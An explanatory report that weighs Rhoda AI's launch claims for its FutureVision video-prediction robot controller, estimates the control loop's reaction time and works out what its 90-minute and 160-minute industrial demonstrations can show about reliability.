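# Rhoda AI's claims for FutureVision in unpredictable industrial environments

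## What did Rhoda AI say FutureVision could do?

FutureVision is a robot control system that Rhoda AI, a company in Palo Alto, California, launched on 10 March 2026. One model uses the robot's recent camera footage to generate a short video of what should happen next, and a second model converts that video into arm movements. Rhoda intends the system for factories and warehouses, especially for jobs that still need people because the parts, packaging or layout keep changing. Nearly all the public information about FutureVision comes from the company, its investors and interviews with its founders rather than from independent tests.

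Rhoda had worked for 18 months without publicity before the launch. Its chief executive and cofounder, Jagdeep Singh, made his career outside robotics. The University of Maryland's *Alumni Hall Of Fame* lists Airsoft, Lightera Networks and Infinera among the companies he founded. He later ran the battery maker QuantumScape until February 2024, when the company announced his successor as chief executive (QuantumScape, 2024). In *Rhoda AI*, an interview by John Koetsier from after the launch, cofounder Andrew Wooten credits the technical idea to Eric Ryan Chan, cofounder and chief science officer. As a doctoral student at Stanford, Chan designed models that generate 3D objects and scenes, according to NVIDIA's *Eric Ryan Chan*. One of his advisers was Gordon Wetzstein, a Stanford professor now also in Rhoda's leadership. Recordings of 3D spaces were scarce, so Chan trained on ordinary images,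 which exist in almost unlimited numbers. Rhoda similarly uses internet video in place of scarce robot recordings. At the launch, the company announced $450 million of new funding at a valuation of $1.7 billion, as Akash Sriram reported for Reuters in *Rhoda AI raises $450 million at $1.7 billion valuation*.

### Why changing conditions stop industrial robots

Most factory robots follow fixed paths. An engineer programs an arm, typically from a maker such as Fanuc or KUKA, to repeat the same movements. This works very well as long as every part arrives in the same place and orientation. If a box arrives at an angle, the arm still goes to where the box should be. Engineers can add cameras and rules to handle variations, but only the ones they foresee. Wooten told Koetsier that these pre-programmed machines are really the only robots that factories use at scale.

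A newer family of robots learns from data. The leading type of model for these robots is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers start with a model that has learned from images and text, so it can already identify a bottle in a picture and describe how to open it. They then train it on robot data until it outputs actions. Much of this data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task with a headset and joysticks, or with sensor gloves, while the system records the camera images and arm movements. Engineers call the broad first stage pre-training and the narrower second stage post-training, which fits the model to one task and one embodiment, or physical type of robot.

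Rhoda objects that VLAs learn about images and words in pre-training but learn about movement only from teleoperation recordings. Those recordings are few and rather alike, because people set up each session deliberately. In a launch-day interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Rhoda AI emerges from stealth with $450M Series A* (2026), Singh argued that such a model fails when the lighting changes, an object is unfamiliar or the arrangement is unexpected. He thought simulation was no better, since engineers also generate simulated data deliberately and miss the rare cases that occur in real workplaces. *mimic-video* (2025), an independent paper on a related design, also describes robot action data as scarce.

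SiliconANGLE's *Rhoda AI raises $450M to build foundational robotics models* (2026) quotes an example Singh gave Bloomberg. If a robot has learned from teleoperation to pick up a phone, changing the phone's angle alone "might be enough" to make the model fail, he said. He said Rhoda's model can generalize because it has seen so many objects at so many angles.

A VLA ought to recognize the turned phone too, because its training images presumably show phones at every angle. Wooten supplied the missing step in Singh's argument when he told Koetsier that a VLA may recognize a bottle but still reach for it unreliably, because it learned recognition from the internet and reaching only from robot data. Video, on this argument, shows how things move and how hands grasp them, which still images and captions mostly do not. The argument is plausible, but Singh was explaining why he expects the approach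 to work, and he described no trial comparing the two kinds of model on the same turned phone.

These criticisms of VLAs come from a competitor. Rhoda AI was fairly careful in its launch release, which granted that VLAs had produced impressive laboratory results but said that "many still struggle" outside the lab. Wooten went further in the later interview, saying that virtually none had made it into real use. *Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video* (2026), a trade-press account in The Robot Report, attributes the criticism to Rhoda.

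### The claims, one by one

The release mixes descriptions of how the system works with results, aims and plans, sometimes within a single paragraph. Separated out, with the words that fix the status of each, the main claims are these:

| Claim | Wording in the release | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on hundreds of millions of internet videos | "pre-trains its models on internet-scale video" | Reported method |
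| Continuous correction in a closed loop | "continuously observes its environment" | Reported method |
| Adaptation to shifting layouts, unseen objects and unpredictable workflows | "designed to adapt to real-world variability" | Design aim |
| New tasks from about ten hours of teleoperation data | "often requiring as little as ten hours" | Reported result |
| Autonomous operation in production environments | "has already demonstrated autonomous operation" | Reported result |
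| Licensing to other companies, for other hardware | "expected over time to be licensed" | Plan |

The amount of video is the easiest of these claims to accept, although the release does not identify the videos. It is harder to establish what the model learned from them. Rhoda says it gained a "strong prior" on motion and physics, meaning a built-in expectation of how things usually move. Singh said the videos include footage with no obvious connection to handling objects, such as waves on a beach, on the theory that a model learns general physics from all of it. According to TBPN Digest's summary, he compared this to ChatGPT, saying nobody trained it on Shakespeare alone. Wooten pointed to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which could produce a horse walking up a hill with believable if imperfect physics. A robot needs greater accuracy, since a gripper closing on a cardboard flap has much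 less room for error than a hoof in a video that only has to look believable. Wooten acknowledged this and said Rhoda spent its first year and a half making a video model fast and accurate enough to control a robot.

In closed-loop control, a robot keeps checking the results of its actions and corrects the next ones. Rhoda AI says FutureVision does this every few hundred milliseconds, while Sriram says the cycle repeats dozens of times per second, which is several times faster. The company contrasts its design with open-loop systems, which make a plan and carry it out without checking. That contrast alone does not separate FutureVision from VLAs, which also take in new camera images as they work. FutureVision's architecture is more distinctive. Rhoda AI's *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* (2026), the technical post that accompanied the launch, calls it a Direct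 Video Action model, or DVA. A causal video model makes the decisions by predicting future frames from past frames only, and an inverse dynamics model works out the robot movements that would produce the predicted change.

Adaptation is central to FutureVision's purpose, but it is also the claim Rhoda worded most cautiously. The company lists shifting layouts, previously unseen objects and unpredictable workflows as things other robots find difficult, then says it was founded to address this gap, which is a statement about its mission. Singh says in the release that the systems are "designed to adapt". Sriram wrote, less cautiously, that Rhoda says its system "can handle the unpredictability of industrial environments". The release gives no success rate for unseen objects or rearranged workplaces, and no comparison with a VLA under the same changes.

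The release includes a testimonial from Jens Wiese, a former Volkswagen Group executive, who praised the system's ability to adapt to conditions that normally require a person to step in. Wiese is managing partner of the venture firm Leitmotif, which the release lists among Rhoda's investors, so his praise isn't independent evidence.

The launch language also makes the amount of unpredictability the company has in mind sound clearer than it is. Wooten told Koetsier that a good early job for the robots has some variability but can branch in only a limited number of ways. He said one reason to start in factories and warehouses instead of homes or hospitals is that they are more structured. This seems sensible, but it means the near-term aim is a repeated task whose details vary within limits, such as opening boxes that arrive in different conditions. A robot could do that well and still fail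 when a supervisor reorganizes the whole line.

The ten-hour figure is a reported result, but "as little as" marks the low end of a range, and "often" leaves open how many tasks come near it. Wooten gave eight to ten hours for a somewhat complex task, such as unpacking goods and recycling the materials. That looks far lower than the amounts Rhoda's side attributes to VLAs, though those vary. TBPN Digest reports tens of thousands of hours from Singh, while Mayfield's *Why We Backed Rhoda AI* (2026) gives thousands. Shorter training would help with adaptation, since a factory could retrain more easily when its products change. But retraining is a different ability from coping with a change on the spot, and the release does not clearly separate the two.

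Rhoda wrote that its technology had already operated autonomously in production environments, where materials, layouts and workflows change continuously. Its example was one evaluation at a high-volume manufacturer, in which the robot processed components in under two minutes per cycle (one complete pass through the task) without human intervention and beat the customer's performance targets. Rhoda's release included neither the targets nor the number of cycles. An evaluation on a working factory floor can still be a trial, which is well short of a customer relying on the robot for daily output. Others soon blurred this distinction. The Robot Report repeated the general statement about production environments without attributing it to Rhoda, and Mayfield said of the evaluation, "That's production." But Wooten later described the work so far to Koetsier as proofs of concept, meaning limited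 trials for customers, and said Rhoda planned to ship into production later in the year.

FutureVision runs Rhoda's own systems today, and the company expects to license it to other firms over time. Rhoda told Reuters that the platform is designed to work with a wide range of hardware, so that manufacturers and logistics operators don't have to rebuild what they have. Singh said customers would access the model through an API, a standard software connection, and mentioned existing KUKA arms.

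Rhoda is also building its own robot, for reasons that bear on its licensing plan. According to TBPN Digest, Singh found no existing machine that could lift 25 kilograms throughout a working day, last three years, and move simply enough for an AI model to simulate accurately. Joints that flex make accurate simulation harder. If a robot's mechanics affect how well the model can control it, a good result on one arm does not guarantee a good result on another maker's arm. Each new embodiment needs its own post-training regardless. The launch release includes no comparison across different robots.

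### Reliability, safety certification and cost

Reuters's story on the launch included a caution that Rhoda's release lacked. Sriram wrote that industry experts expect reliability, safety certification and cost to remain key hurdles to the large-scale use of general-purpose robots. He did not name the experts, and the remark concerns the whole industry rather than FutureVision specifically. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* similarly lists safe operation without fences, sustained uptime, greater dexterity and mobility, and radically lower cost among the conditions for moving from pilots to wide deployment.

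Wooten conceded much of this about humanoid robots in his interview with Koetsier. He said that almost none of them have the safety certificates that a factory or warehouse requires, that many can lift only about three kilograms, and that a factory cannot accept a motor that burns out every week. For now, Rhoda runs its model on an industrial arm that is already certified and can lift enough for the work. The robot it is developing will have wheels, partly because a robot on legs can fall on someone when an operator presses the emergency stop.

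An arm's safety certificate does not cover how often a learned controller drops a part or picks up the wrong one. Wooten regards that kind of reliability as a special case of generalization, because a reliable robot can complete the task in every variation it may meet. If he is right, being reliable is much the same as being able to adapt, and a robot that stops for help whenever the boxes change has not shown either ability.

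Wooten estimated that staffing one workstation costs $200,000 to $300,000 a year or more in a plant that runs three shifts. Mayfield projects about $100 million in yearly revenue from 1,000 robots, or roughly $100,000 per robot. At those figures, a customer would save a lot if the robot replaced the people at the workstation on all three shifts. If someone had to stay nearby to clear jams and restart it, much of the saving would go to that person's wages.

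## How does FutureVision adjust a robot's movements as conditions change?

FutureVision replaces its plan several times a second. Suppose an arm is reaching for a metal part in a tray and someone nudges the tray. The current video prediction still leads to the old position, but the next one starts from images of the tray in its new position, so the arm changes course. How well this works depends mostly on how quickly a new prediction reaches the arm and whether the change is visible to a camera. Rhoda has described the method in some detail, but its launch release contains no measured reaction time.

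### One turn of the loop

According to Rhoda AI's technical post, each prediction is based mostly on recent video from the robot's own cameras. The system takes in hundreds of frames, while most VLAs take in only a few. It also uses proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own body, chiefly the positions of its joints, of which Rhoda's current industrial arm has seven. Developers can add other inputs, such as an instruction in words.

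The causal video model uses these inputs to continue the footage for a short time. In the tray example, the new frames show the gripper moving toward the part and starting to close. They also show whatever else is in view, such as a conveyor bringing the next tray. One prediction therefore covers both what the robot should do and how its surroundings will change meanwhile. This is what Rhoda means when it says the video model is responsible for the decisions. An ordinary video generator could continue the same footage in many believable ways, including one where the arm never moves. Post-training on recordings of the task makes the model likely to generate a useful continuation.

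The inverse dynamics model then works out the movements. It finds the commands that would produce a given result, whereas a forward model predicts the result of a given command. If the gripper is four centimeters further left in a predicted frame than in the current one, the model outputs the joint movements to move it there. It doesn't need information about the task, because the video already contains the goal.

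The conversion is specific to one type of robot, since an arm with longer segments needs different joint movements to produce the same shift in the image. Each new type of robot therefore needs its own post-training. This also helps explain Singh's preference, reported by TBPN Digest, for joints that do not flex. With a flexible joint, the same command can move the gripper by different amounts depending on the weight it carries, so the right command can't be determined from the image alone.

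Splitting the work between two models makes failures easier to diagnose. If the predicted video shows the gripper closing beside the part, the video model is at fault. If the video is right and the arm still misses, the fault lies in the conversion or the mechanics. Rhoda AI says developers can watch predicted videos to inspect decisions, compare configurations and verify safe behavior. The claim about verifying safe behavior is the hardest to accept as stated, because a predicted video shows what the robot will attempt, and a clip in which the part stays in the gripper is weak evidence that a real part will stay there.

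Once the arm starts to move, the cameras record what actually happens. FutureVision adds these real frames to its history and discards the frames it predicted for the same moments. If the model predicted that a cardboard flap would fold back but it tore, the next prediction starts from a torn flap.

Without this replacement, errors would build up, because each generated clip would become the starting point for the next. Wooten told Koetsier that the model can also feed its own predictions back in deliberately, either to look perhaps 30 seconds ahead or to branch into several ways of assembling something so that the system can pick the one that succeeds. He compared this to human reasoning, and the ordinary loop to doing a task subconsciously. He doubted that predicting what a human worker will do 30 seconds ahead would be much use. He was describing what the model could do, and gave no results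 for industrial work.

New instructions would enter the loop in a similar way. Wooten said Rhoda would probably use an existing language model to break a conversation into short commands, such as moving left and picking up a ball, and would condition the generated video on each command. This was a plan at the time of the interview.

### Making video prediction fast enough

Most video models take around 30 seconds to generate a clip, Wooten told Koetsier. A robot cannot wait that long. Physical Intelligence (2025), a San Francisco company that develops VLAs, explained that a slow chatbot annoys its user, but a slow robot handing over a hot coffee may spill it in someone's lap, because the world keeps changing while the model computes. A controller that must generate video before moving has the same problem and more to compute. Rhoda uses three techniques to manage the delay, one in training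 and two in operation.

In a causal video model, each frame can influence only the frames that come after it. Once the model has processed a frame, nothing later can change the result, so the system can store it and reuse it. Many other video generators process a whole clip together, letting late frames influence early ones, so they have to compute everything again when a new frame arrives. Engineers call storing and reusing these results KV-caching, after the "keys" and "values" that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language and video models, computes for each piece of its input. With 300 frames of history and five new ones, the model has to process five frames instead of 305. It still uses the stored results for every prediction, so a long history adds some computation.

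Long histories also take a lot of computing to process during training. Rhoda uses a technique called context amortization, which spreads that computing over many predictions. In one pass over a long clip, the model can make many practice predictions, each starting at a different point and using only the frames before it. Causality also makes this possible, because the history up to frame 200 is the same whether the clip ends there or continues to frame 300. If the model instead processed 300 frames, predicted the next few and moved on to another clip, nearly all the computing would go into the history, and the model would learn from only a handful of predicted frames. A robot at work benefits indirectly, because Rhoda can train the model on histories as long as those it will have in operation.

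The remaining technique, leapfrog inference, has the robot carry out one prediction while the system computes the next, so the robot can move continuously. Inference means running a trained model. In the simplest arrangement, the robot would stop after each movement, take in new images and stand still while the model computed what to do next. If computing took a quarter of a second and each movement half a second, the arm would be motionless a third of the time.

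Each prediction takes time to compute, so by the time it is ready, the images behind it are out of date and the arm has moved. If the new movement began from the arm's position in those images, the arm would jerk backward. The system therefore has to join each new prediction to the arm's current position. Video prediction is reasonably well suited to this because the predicted frames cover the time spent computing.

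In *MIT-Developed VLA Framework Cuts Robot Execution Latency by 11 Times*, McLeod (2026) described VLASH, a method that lets VLAs compute during movement, much as Rhoda's system does. Its developers reported smooth, accurate and fast reactions. This is outside support for the general approach, but VLASH runs on a different kind of model, so its elevenfold improvement cannot be assumed to apply to FutureVision. The result also suggests that slow, stop-and-go reactions need not be a permanent limitation of VLAs.

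### How often the loop runs

Published accounts disagree on how fast FutureVision runs. Rhoda AI's launch release gives an interval of a few hundred milliseconds, or roughly two to five times a second. The company's technical post describes the rate as "multiple times per second". Wooten declined to give Koetsier an exact figure but said video prediction happens a couple of times a second or more, with new camera input recalibrating it every couple of hundred milliseconds. These three accounts are consistent, but in the Reuters story Sriram put the rate at "dozens of times per second". Even two dozen would leave only about 40 milliseconds for each cycle, too large a difference to be explained by rounding.

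The Reuters figure may refer to a different layer of the system. Robots usually run several control processes at different speeds. *TWIRL #23*, a newsletter guide to running AI models on robots, describes a stack of layers with speeds ranging from a few actions per second to thousands, in which the slow layers select actions for the fast ones to carry out (Carr, 2026). Wooten similarly separated the video prediction from what he called lower-level control. A low-level controller might compare a planned joint movement with the joint's actual position and correct the motor many times before the next video prediction arrives. "Dozens of times per second" would be an ordinary rate for sending commands to an arm.

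The figure could also be a frame rate, since video commonly runs at 24 or 30 frames per second and a model that generates it faster than real time produces dozens of frames each second. But neither explanation fits Sriram's description, which covers the whole cycle of predicting what is about to happen and translating the prediction into movement. A few hundred milliseconds is the better figure for that cycle, because the company gave it in a release and both the technical post and Wooten's account are consistent with it. All three sources come from Rhoda, so their agreement doesn't show that anyone has measured the cycle.

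On a factory floor, a fast low-level controller can correct a joint's motion when friction or the weight of a part pulls it off course, but it has no information about the tray. If the tray moves, the controller will guide the gripper accurately to the tray's old position until a new video prediction arrives.

### A reconstruction of the reaction time

Wooten told Koetsier that each prediction extends about half a second into the future and that the video model runs twice as fast as real time. Generating half a second of video therefore takes about a quarter of a second. This rough estimate of the delay is calculated from rounded figures, not measured. It assumes that the quarter-second includes all the computing, that the arm responds at once, and that each new prediction replaces the old one as soon as it is ready.

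Suppose the system takes in images at time zero. The prediction based on them is ready at 0.25 seconds. The system then takes in new images and has the next prediction ready at 0.50 seconds. If the tray moves just after time zero, the images from time zero miss the change. The images from 0.25 seconds include it, and the arm's movement changes at 0.50 seconds. In general, if *T* is the time between observations and *L* is the time from an observation to the movement based on it, then

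longest delay = *T* + *L* = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 seconds.

A change that happens just before an observation affects the movement after *L*, or 0.25 seconds. For changes at random moments, the average delay is *L* + *T*/2, or about 0.38 seconds. A person usually takes about a quarter of a second to react to a simple visual signal, so FutureVision would on average be a little slower than an attentive worker.

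On a conveyor moving at 0.3 meters per second, a part travels 15 centimeters in half a second. Wooten also allowed 100 milliseconds for getting a prediction from a remote computer to the robot and processing it there, which raises the longest delay to 0.6 seconds and the distance to 18 centimeters. The delays grow if the robot carries out every half-second prediction to its end before starting the next:

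| How the robot uses each prediction | Where the model runs | Longest delay | Distance at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it as soon as the next is ready | On site | 0.50 s | 15 cm |
| Replaces it as soon as the next is ready | Remotely, with 100 ms added | 0.60 s | 18 cm |
| Carries it out to the end | On site | 0.75 s | 22.5 cm |
| Carries it out to the end | Remotely, with 100 ms added | 0.85 s | 25.5 cm |

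Early replacement fits Wooten's description better. It gives a new prediction every 250 milliseconds, close to his "couple hundred". Carrying out each prediction in full would give a new one only every half second, and would require predictions that reach three-quarters of a second beyond the latest images, further than the half-second he mentioned.

The 15 centimeters is how far the part travels before the robot can respond to something unexpected, but steady travel along a belt is predictable. A few frames show that the part is moving and roughly how fast, and a good video model will continue that motion, so the gripper heads for where the part is going to be. This is probably the best practical argument for controlling a robot through prediction, since the prediction makes up for part of the computing delay. If the belt stops, the last prediction from before the stop still has the part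 moving, and the gripper may aim up to 15 centimeters too far along the belt before a correction arrives.

### Running the model on site or in the cloud

Generating video several times a second takes powerful processors, which can be in an edge computer or a cloud computer. An edge computer is in or near the robot, which keeps delays short. A cloud computer is in a data center, where it can be larger and serve many robots, but every image and prediction has to cross a network. Wooten told Koetsier that Rhoda has used both for video prediction, but that low-level control should always run at the edge.

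The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the largest developers of robot models, such as NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, to adopt a similar split, running their heavy models in data centers and leaving a small model on the robot for low-level control and safety. It names latency as the main drawback, along with poor connectivity, which rules out the cloud in some places. Smaller developers may prefer to keep everything on board at first because their robots work in narrow, controlled settings. Rhoda's fixed industrial arms would suit either arrangement because a cabinet of processors can sit beside them. The wheeled robot Rhoda is developing will have less room for processors and a battery to conserve.

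Using a larger remote computer can be worth the extra delay. *What if robots didn't need all their AI onboard?* (Potts, 2026) reports Microsoft Research findings that moving the computing off a robot can improve its success at tasks and its efficiency. The likely reason is that a data center can run a more capable model, or the same model faster. The findings do not concern FutureVision, but they make it reasonable to treat cloud operation as a real option for Rhoda.

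Wooten argued that predicting half a second ahead makes the cloud workable, because enough of the prediction remains to be useful after 100 milliseconds of transfer. His figures only just support this, since 250 milliseconds of computing and 100 of transfer leave 150 milliseconds of the prediction. The next prediction, based on images taken at 0.25 seconds, would arrive at 0.60 seconds, but the old one runs out at 0.50, so the arm would have no current prediction to follow for a tenth of a second.

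Making each prediction longer would not close the gap, because at twice real time a longer video takes proportionally longer to generate. Rhoda would have to generate video faster or start computing each prediction before the last was finished. At three times real time, the same schedule would deliver each new prediction after about 0.43 seconds, slightly before the robot needed it. Wooten was speaking in round numbers, so the gap may not exist in the actual system, but the calculation shows how little slack there is. A network delay of a few hundred milliseconds could leave the robot without a prediction, and it would then have to slow down, hold still or continue without new guidance. A factory buying the cloud version would want to know which the robot does.

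### Disturbances it can correct, and those it may miss

Such a loop most easily handles a visible change that happens once and then stays put, such as a box arriving at an angle, a person pushing a tray aside, or a part rolling a few centimeters and stopping. Half a second later, the arm can be heading for the new position, almost regardless of how fast the object moved. If the change happens in the last half second before the gripper closes, no correction can arrive in time. The robot may still recover, because the next images show an empty gripper and a new prediction can start another attempt.

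Irregular motion is harder to handle because the part keeps moving in ways the model cannot predict while it computes. If a gripper can tolerate an error of one centimeter and the longest delay is half a second, unpredicted movement has to stay below two centimeters per second during the grasp. A loosely packed bag that slowly settles might meet that limit, but a part swinging from a hook probably would not, unless the swing was regular enough for the video model to predict.

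Some events end before the loop can respond. A part knocked off a bench 90 centimeters high hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds. Carr observed that the fast visual and reflex layers a general-purpose robot would need to dodge a thrown baseball barely exist yet. A person's hand moving at one meter per second travels half a meter in half a second, which is much too far to rely on video prediction for safety. Workers need separate safety equipment that reacts much faster, such as a light barrier around the robot or a collision stop built into the arm.

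A faster loop would not reveal objects that the cameras cannot see. A closed box hides its contents, and the gripper often blocks the view at the moment of contact, when accuracy matters most. FutureVision's long camera history should help if a part was visible a few seconds earlier, because the model can use the part's last known position. The history cannot help with a staple under a flap that no camera recorded. The model will still generate some picture of what lies underneath, based on similar boxes in its training, and that picture may look convincing.

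Contact forces are probably the most serious weakness for industrial work. Two videos of a gripper holding a metal part can look identical even if one gripper is squeezing ten times harder. When a plug jams halfway into a socket, the image almost stops changing as the force rises. A movement derived from images therefore doesn't by itself determine how hard to push. In *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, O'Shei (2026) raised this concern about a related model from the video company Runway, writing that it remains to be seen whether such models hold up when unexpected contact breaks the visual prediction.

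FutureVision can detect some contact through proprioception, which is one of its inputs. A joint that stops short of its commanded position is a sign that something is in the way. On some robots, proprioception also includes the torque at each joint, which measures the resistance more directly. An industrial arm's low-level controller can also limit its force or yield slightly when the arm meets an obstacle, well before the next video prediction. Soft materials also make force visible. A cardboard flap bends as the gripper pushes it, while a steel bracket barely moves. Opening boxes should therefore be easier for a robot of this design than pressing metal parts together, even if the two jobs vary by the same amount.

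After FutureVision detects a change, its new prediction must also show a sensible response, which the video model can draw only from its training. Recordings of mostly smooth, successful work may contain very few recoveries, so a model trained on them could predict success again from the same awkward position and send the arm into the same failed grasp several times. Running the loop faster would only repeat the failure more often. It helps to include suitable recoveries in the training data and give the model enough memory to cover its earlier attempts.

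## Which industrial tasks did the company show, and how reliable were the robots?

Rhoda showed its robots doing two jobs for industrial customers: emptying boxes of bearings, and clearing and folding large containers. An uncut video of the box job lasts 90 minutes, and one run of the container job lasted 160 minutes. Many robot demonstrations last only a minute or two. Rhoda gave no failure rate for either job, so the length of the runs is the best available guide to reliability, though only a rough one.

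### Emptying boxes of bearings

Parts often reach a factory in packaging that suits the supplier and shipping better than the assembly line, so someone has to move them into the plant's own containers and deal with the waste. Warehouse staff call this decanting. In Rhoda AI's technical post, two robot arms decant 10-kilogram boxes of bearings, the metal parts that let shafts and wheels turn smoothly. The arms open each box, empty the bearings into a tote (a reusable plastic bin), sort the packaging and start on the next box.

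Each step makes the next one less predictable. Cardboard flaps bend and spring back, and their behavior depends on the tape and on how roughly the carrier treated the box. When the arms tip the box, the bearings slide and the weight shifts. The arms then have to pick up the packaging, whose shape depends on how the box was opened and tipped, and put it in the right place. This sorting is commercially important because a robot that could only open boxes would still need a worker at the station to do the rest.

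Rhoda says its models handle multi-step tasks like this "end-to-end", meaning that the same model does the whole job without an engineer's script to decide when one step ends and the next begins. The video shows the steps, but the lack of a script is something Rhoda reports. Footage of a scripted robot could look much the same, at least until something went wrong.

Outside Rhoda's own pages, *Why traditional robotics data collection is obsolete and what replaces it* (Oitzman, 2026) introduces a podcast interview with Eric Chan and includes a video of a two-armed robot decanting while running on a DVA. The video is included as an illustration, with no count of boxes or failures.

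### Folding down containers

In Rhoda's container-breakdown task, robots clear debris from 50-pound (23-kilogram) reusable containers and fold them flat. Manufacturers ship many bulk parts in large containers like these, and folding them lets a truck carry more of them back empty. The debris has to come out first because it could keep the walls from lying flat.

Folding containers probably tests different abilities from decanting. A container is much larger than the gripper, and its walls swing on hinges, so the arm has to push along an arc. A wall that sticks also needs extra force, which the cameras barely show. A robot that folds containers for 160 minutes is therefore handling some contact forces, although a hinged wall tolerates far more error than a plug going into a socket.

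Removing debris from used containers is more likely than handling bearings to expose the model to objects absent from its robot recordings. A box of bearings has predictable contents, but a used container might hold a scrap of plastic, a piece of cardboard or something nobody expected, and the robot has to pick out whatever is not part of the container. Rhoda does not report how often the robot encountered objects absent from the recordings.

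### The "component-processing" result

The only speed figure comes from the evaluation at a high-volume manufacturer, where the robot took under two minutes per cycle and beat the customer's targets. Rhoda AI called the job a "component-processing workflow" in the launch release but did not specify the components or what the robot did to them.

Press coverage added nothing on this point. The Robot Report attributed the result to Rhoda, while Moore (2026), in *New Robotic AI Platform Targets High-Variability Manufacturing Tasks*, repeated it almost word for word as fact. Neither named the task. Oitzman's page shows decanting but does not give a cycle time or mention the evaluation.

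Decanting is still a reasonable guess for the "component processing" task. Bearings are components, a high-volume manufacturer would receive them in large numbers, and two minutes is a believable time for opening a box, emptying it and sorting the waste. Container breakdown fits the name less well. But "component processing" could also mean sorting parts or loading them into a machine, so the two-minute figure may come from a job Rhoda never showed in public.

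If the figure does apply to decanting, one station handles at least 30 boxes an hour, or 300 kilograms of bearings. That speed is hard to judge without knowing how long a worker takes. If a worker needs one minute per box, the plant would need two robots to keep up with one person, and the saving Wooten described for each workstation would have to pay for both. The customer's satisfaction suggests that two minutes was fast enough for the evaluation, but the customer may have set an easier target for a trial than it sets for its staff. "Under two minutes" could also be an average, a typical time or the best one.

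### Torn bags are not a new layout

Rhoda lists torn bags, broken straps, odd orientations and random debris across the two tasks. These would be hard for a conventional robot to handle. A torn bag can spill when an arm lifts it, the loose end of a broken strap can catch on the gripper, and an object lying the wrong way up may hide the place where the arm would normally grip it. Nobody could write rules in advance for every piece of debris that might end up in a container.

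The launch claim was wider, because it mentioned changing layouts and workflows as well as materials. Read closely, those words describe production environments in general, but a reader could easily take them to mean that Rhoda's robots had already coped with all three kinds of change. The irregularities in the two tasks mostly concern materials:

| Change | Example | Among the disorder Rhoda lists? |
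|---|---|---|
| Condition of the material | A bag tears or a strap breaks | Yes |
| Position of an object | A box arrives the wrong way around | Yes |
| Unplanned objects | Scraps lie in a container | Yes |
| Layout of the station | The tote moves to the other side of the arms | No |
| Workflow | The customer wants the bearings counted first | No |

The examples of a changed layout and workflow are hypothetical, but they show why these changes are harder than a torn bag. Even when a bag tears badly, the bearings still go into a tote in the usual place, a goal that appears many times in the robot's training recordings. If someone moves the tote, the camera view no longer matches the recordings, and the arms may not reach it. A new workflow could be worse, because post-training has made the old job the most likely continuation of the video. Unless an instruction or new training changes that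 prediction, the robot may keep emptying boxes smoothly without counting anything.

Rhoda's choice of early jobs also limits how much the layout can change. Wooten told Koetsier that industrial arms usually sit on a fixed platform and that the company is starting with "fixed use cases". He acknowledged that in kitting, where a worker gathers a set of items into one package, a method that needs eight to ten hours of training for each new type of item "practically doesn't work" if a new type arrives every couple of hours. Rhoda is researching faster ways to instruct a robot, including human demonstrations.

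To test whether a robot can handle new surroundings, a developer has to try it in several places and count the successes. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, has done this in homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reported that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where only a whole task, such as making a bed, counted as a success. A model trained without Figure's data on human behavior completed 9%. These are also a company's own figures, and homes differ from one another more than bearing stations do, so the results are weak evidence of how well FutureVision would perform. Rhoda could easily use the same method, however, by installing one decanting model at ten stations with different layouts, giving it no further training and reporting how many boxes it finished at each.

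### The arithmetic of a 90-minute run

Rhoda says in its technical post that its models perform complex tasks "reliably" but gives no percentage. Calculating the highest reliability the decanting video could demonstrate requires assuming that each box takes two minutes, a figure borrowed from the component-processing task, and that no box in the video needed a person's help.

Ninety minutes then gives 45 cycles without a failure. That does not make the true failure rate zero, just as a coin that lands heads three times may still have a tails side. If each cycle has the same probability *p* of failing, and one failure does not affect the next, the chance of 45 successes in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 45 times. The highest failure rate compatible with the run at 95% confidence is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

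(1 − *p*)^45 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/45) ≈ 0.064.

A perfect video is therefore compatible with a robot that fails on up to 6.4% of boxes, or about one in 16. The true rate could also be a hundredth of that. A station running all day at two minutes per box completes 720 cycles, so small differences in the rate quickly add up:

| True failure rate | Chance of 45 cycles without a failure | Failures in a 720-cycle day |
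|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | Fewer than 1 |
| 1% | 64% | About 7 |
| 3% | 25% | About 22 |
| 6.4% | 5% | About 46 |

The difference between seven and 46 stoppages a day would matter to a factory. If each stoppage takes five minutes of a worker's time, including the walk to the station, a robot with a 1% failure rate needs about 36 minutes of help a day. One person per shift could look after ten such robots and still have most of the shift free. At a 6.4% failure rate, each robot needs nearly four hours of help a day. Ten would need 38 hours, which is more than one person per shift can provide. The 90-minute video is consistent with either rate.

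Wooten expects factories to be fairly tolerant at first. He told Koetsier that early humanoids would benefit from being in places that, unlike homes, already have maintenance staff. This is a sensible reason to start in factories, and it means a robot could be useful well before it could run unattended, provided the customer knows how much attention it will need.

The upper limit depends on the assumption that each box took two minutes. At one minute per box, the video would contain 90 cycles and the limit would fall to 3.3%. At three minutes, it would contain 30 cycles and the limit would rise to 9.5%. Counting stoppages per hour avoids this assumption. For a run without a stoppage, the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the length of the run in hours. This is two stoppages an hour for the 90-minute run. If the 160-minute container run also had no stoppages, its limit is about 1.1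 an hour, or 27 a day. The container run is then the stronger result on this measure, but it falls far short of showing that a robot could work through a night shift alone.

Longer runs would quickly tighten these limits. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of boxes fail, Rhoda would need 299 consecutive cycles without a failure, which would take about ten hours at two minutes each. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take 2,995 cycles, or just over four days. Neither test seems excessive for a machine that, according to Wooten, has to be reliable for three years. A run with a few failures would also be informative if Rhoda counted them.

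All of this assumes that each box is an independent trial, which favors the robot. Packaging problems tend to occur together, because rain soaks a whole pallet or a supplier changes its tape. Forty-five boxes from one good pallet are therefore weaker evidence of reliability than 45 boxes from different deliveries. A defect that affects one box in 200 also has an 80% chance of not appearing in a 45-box video, yet the robot would encounter it three or four times in a full day.

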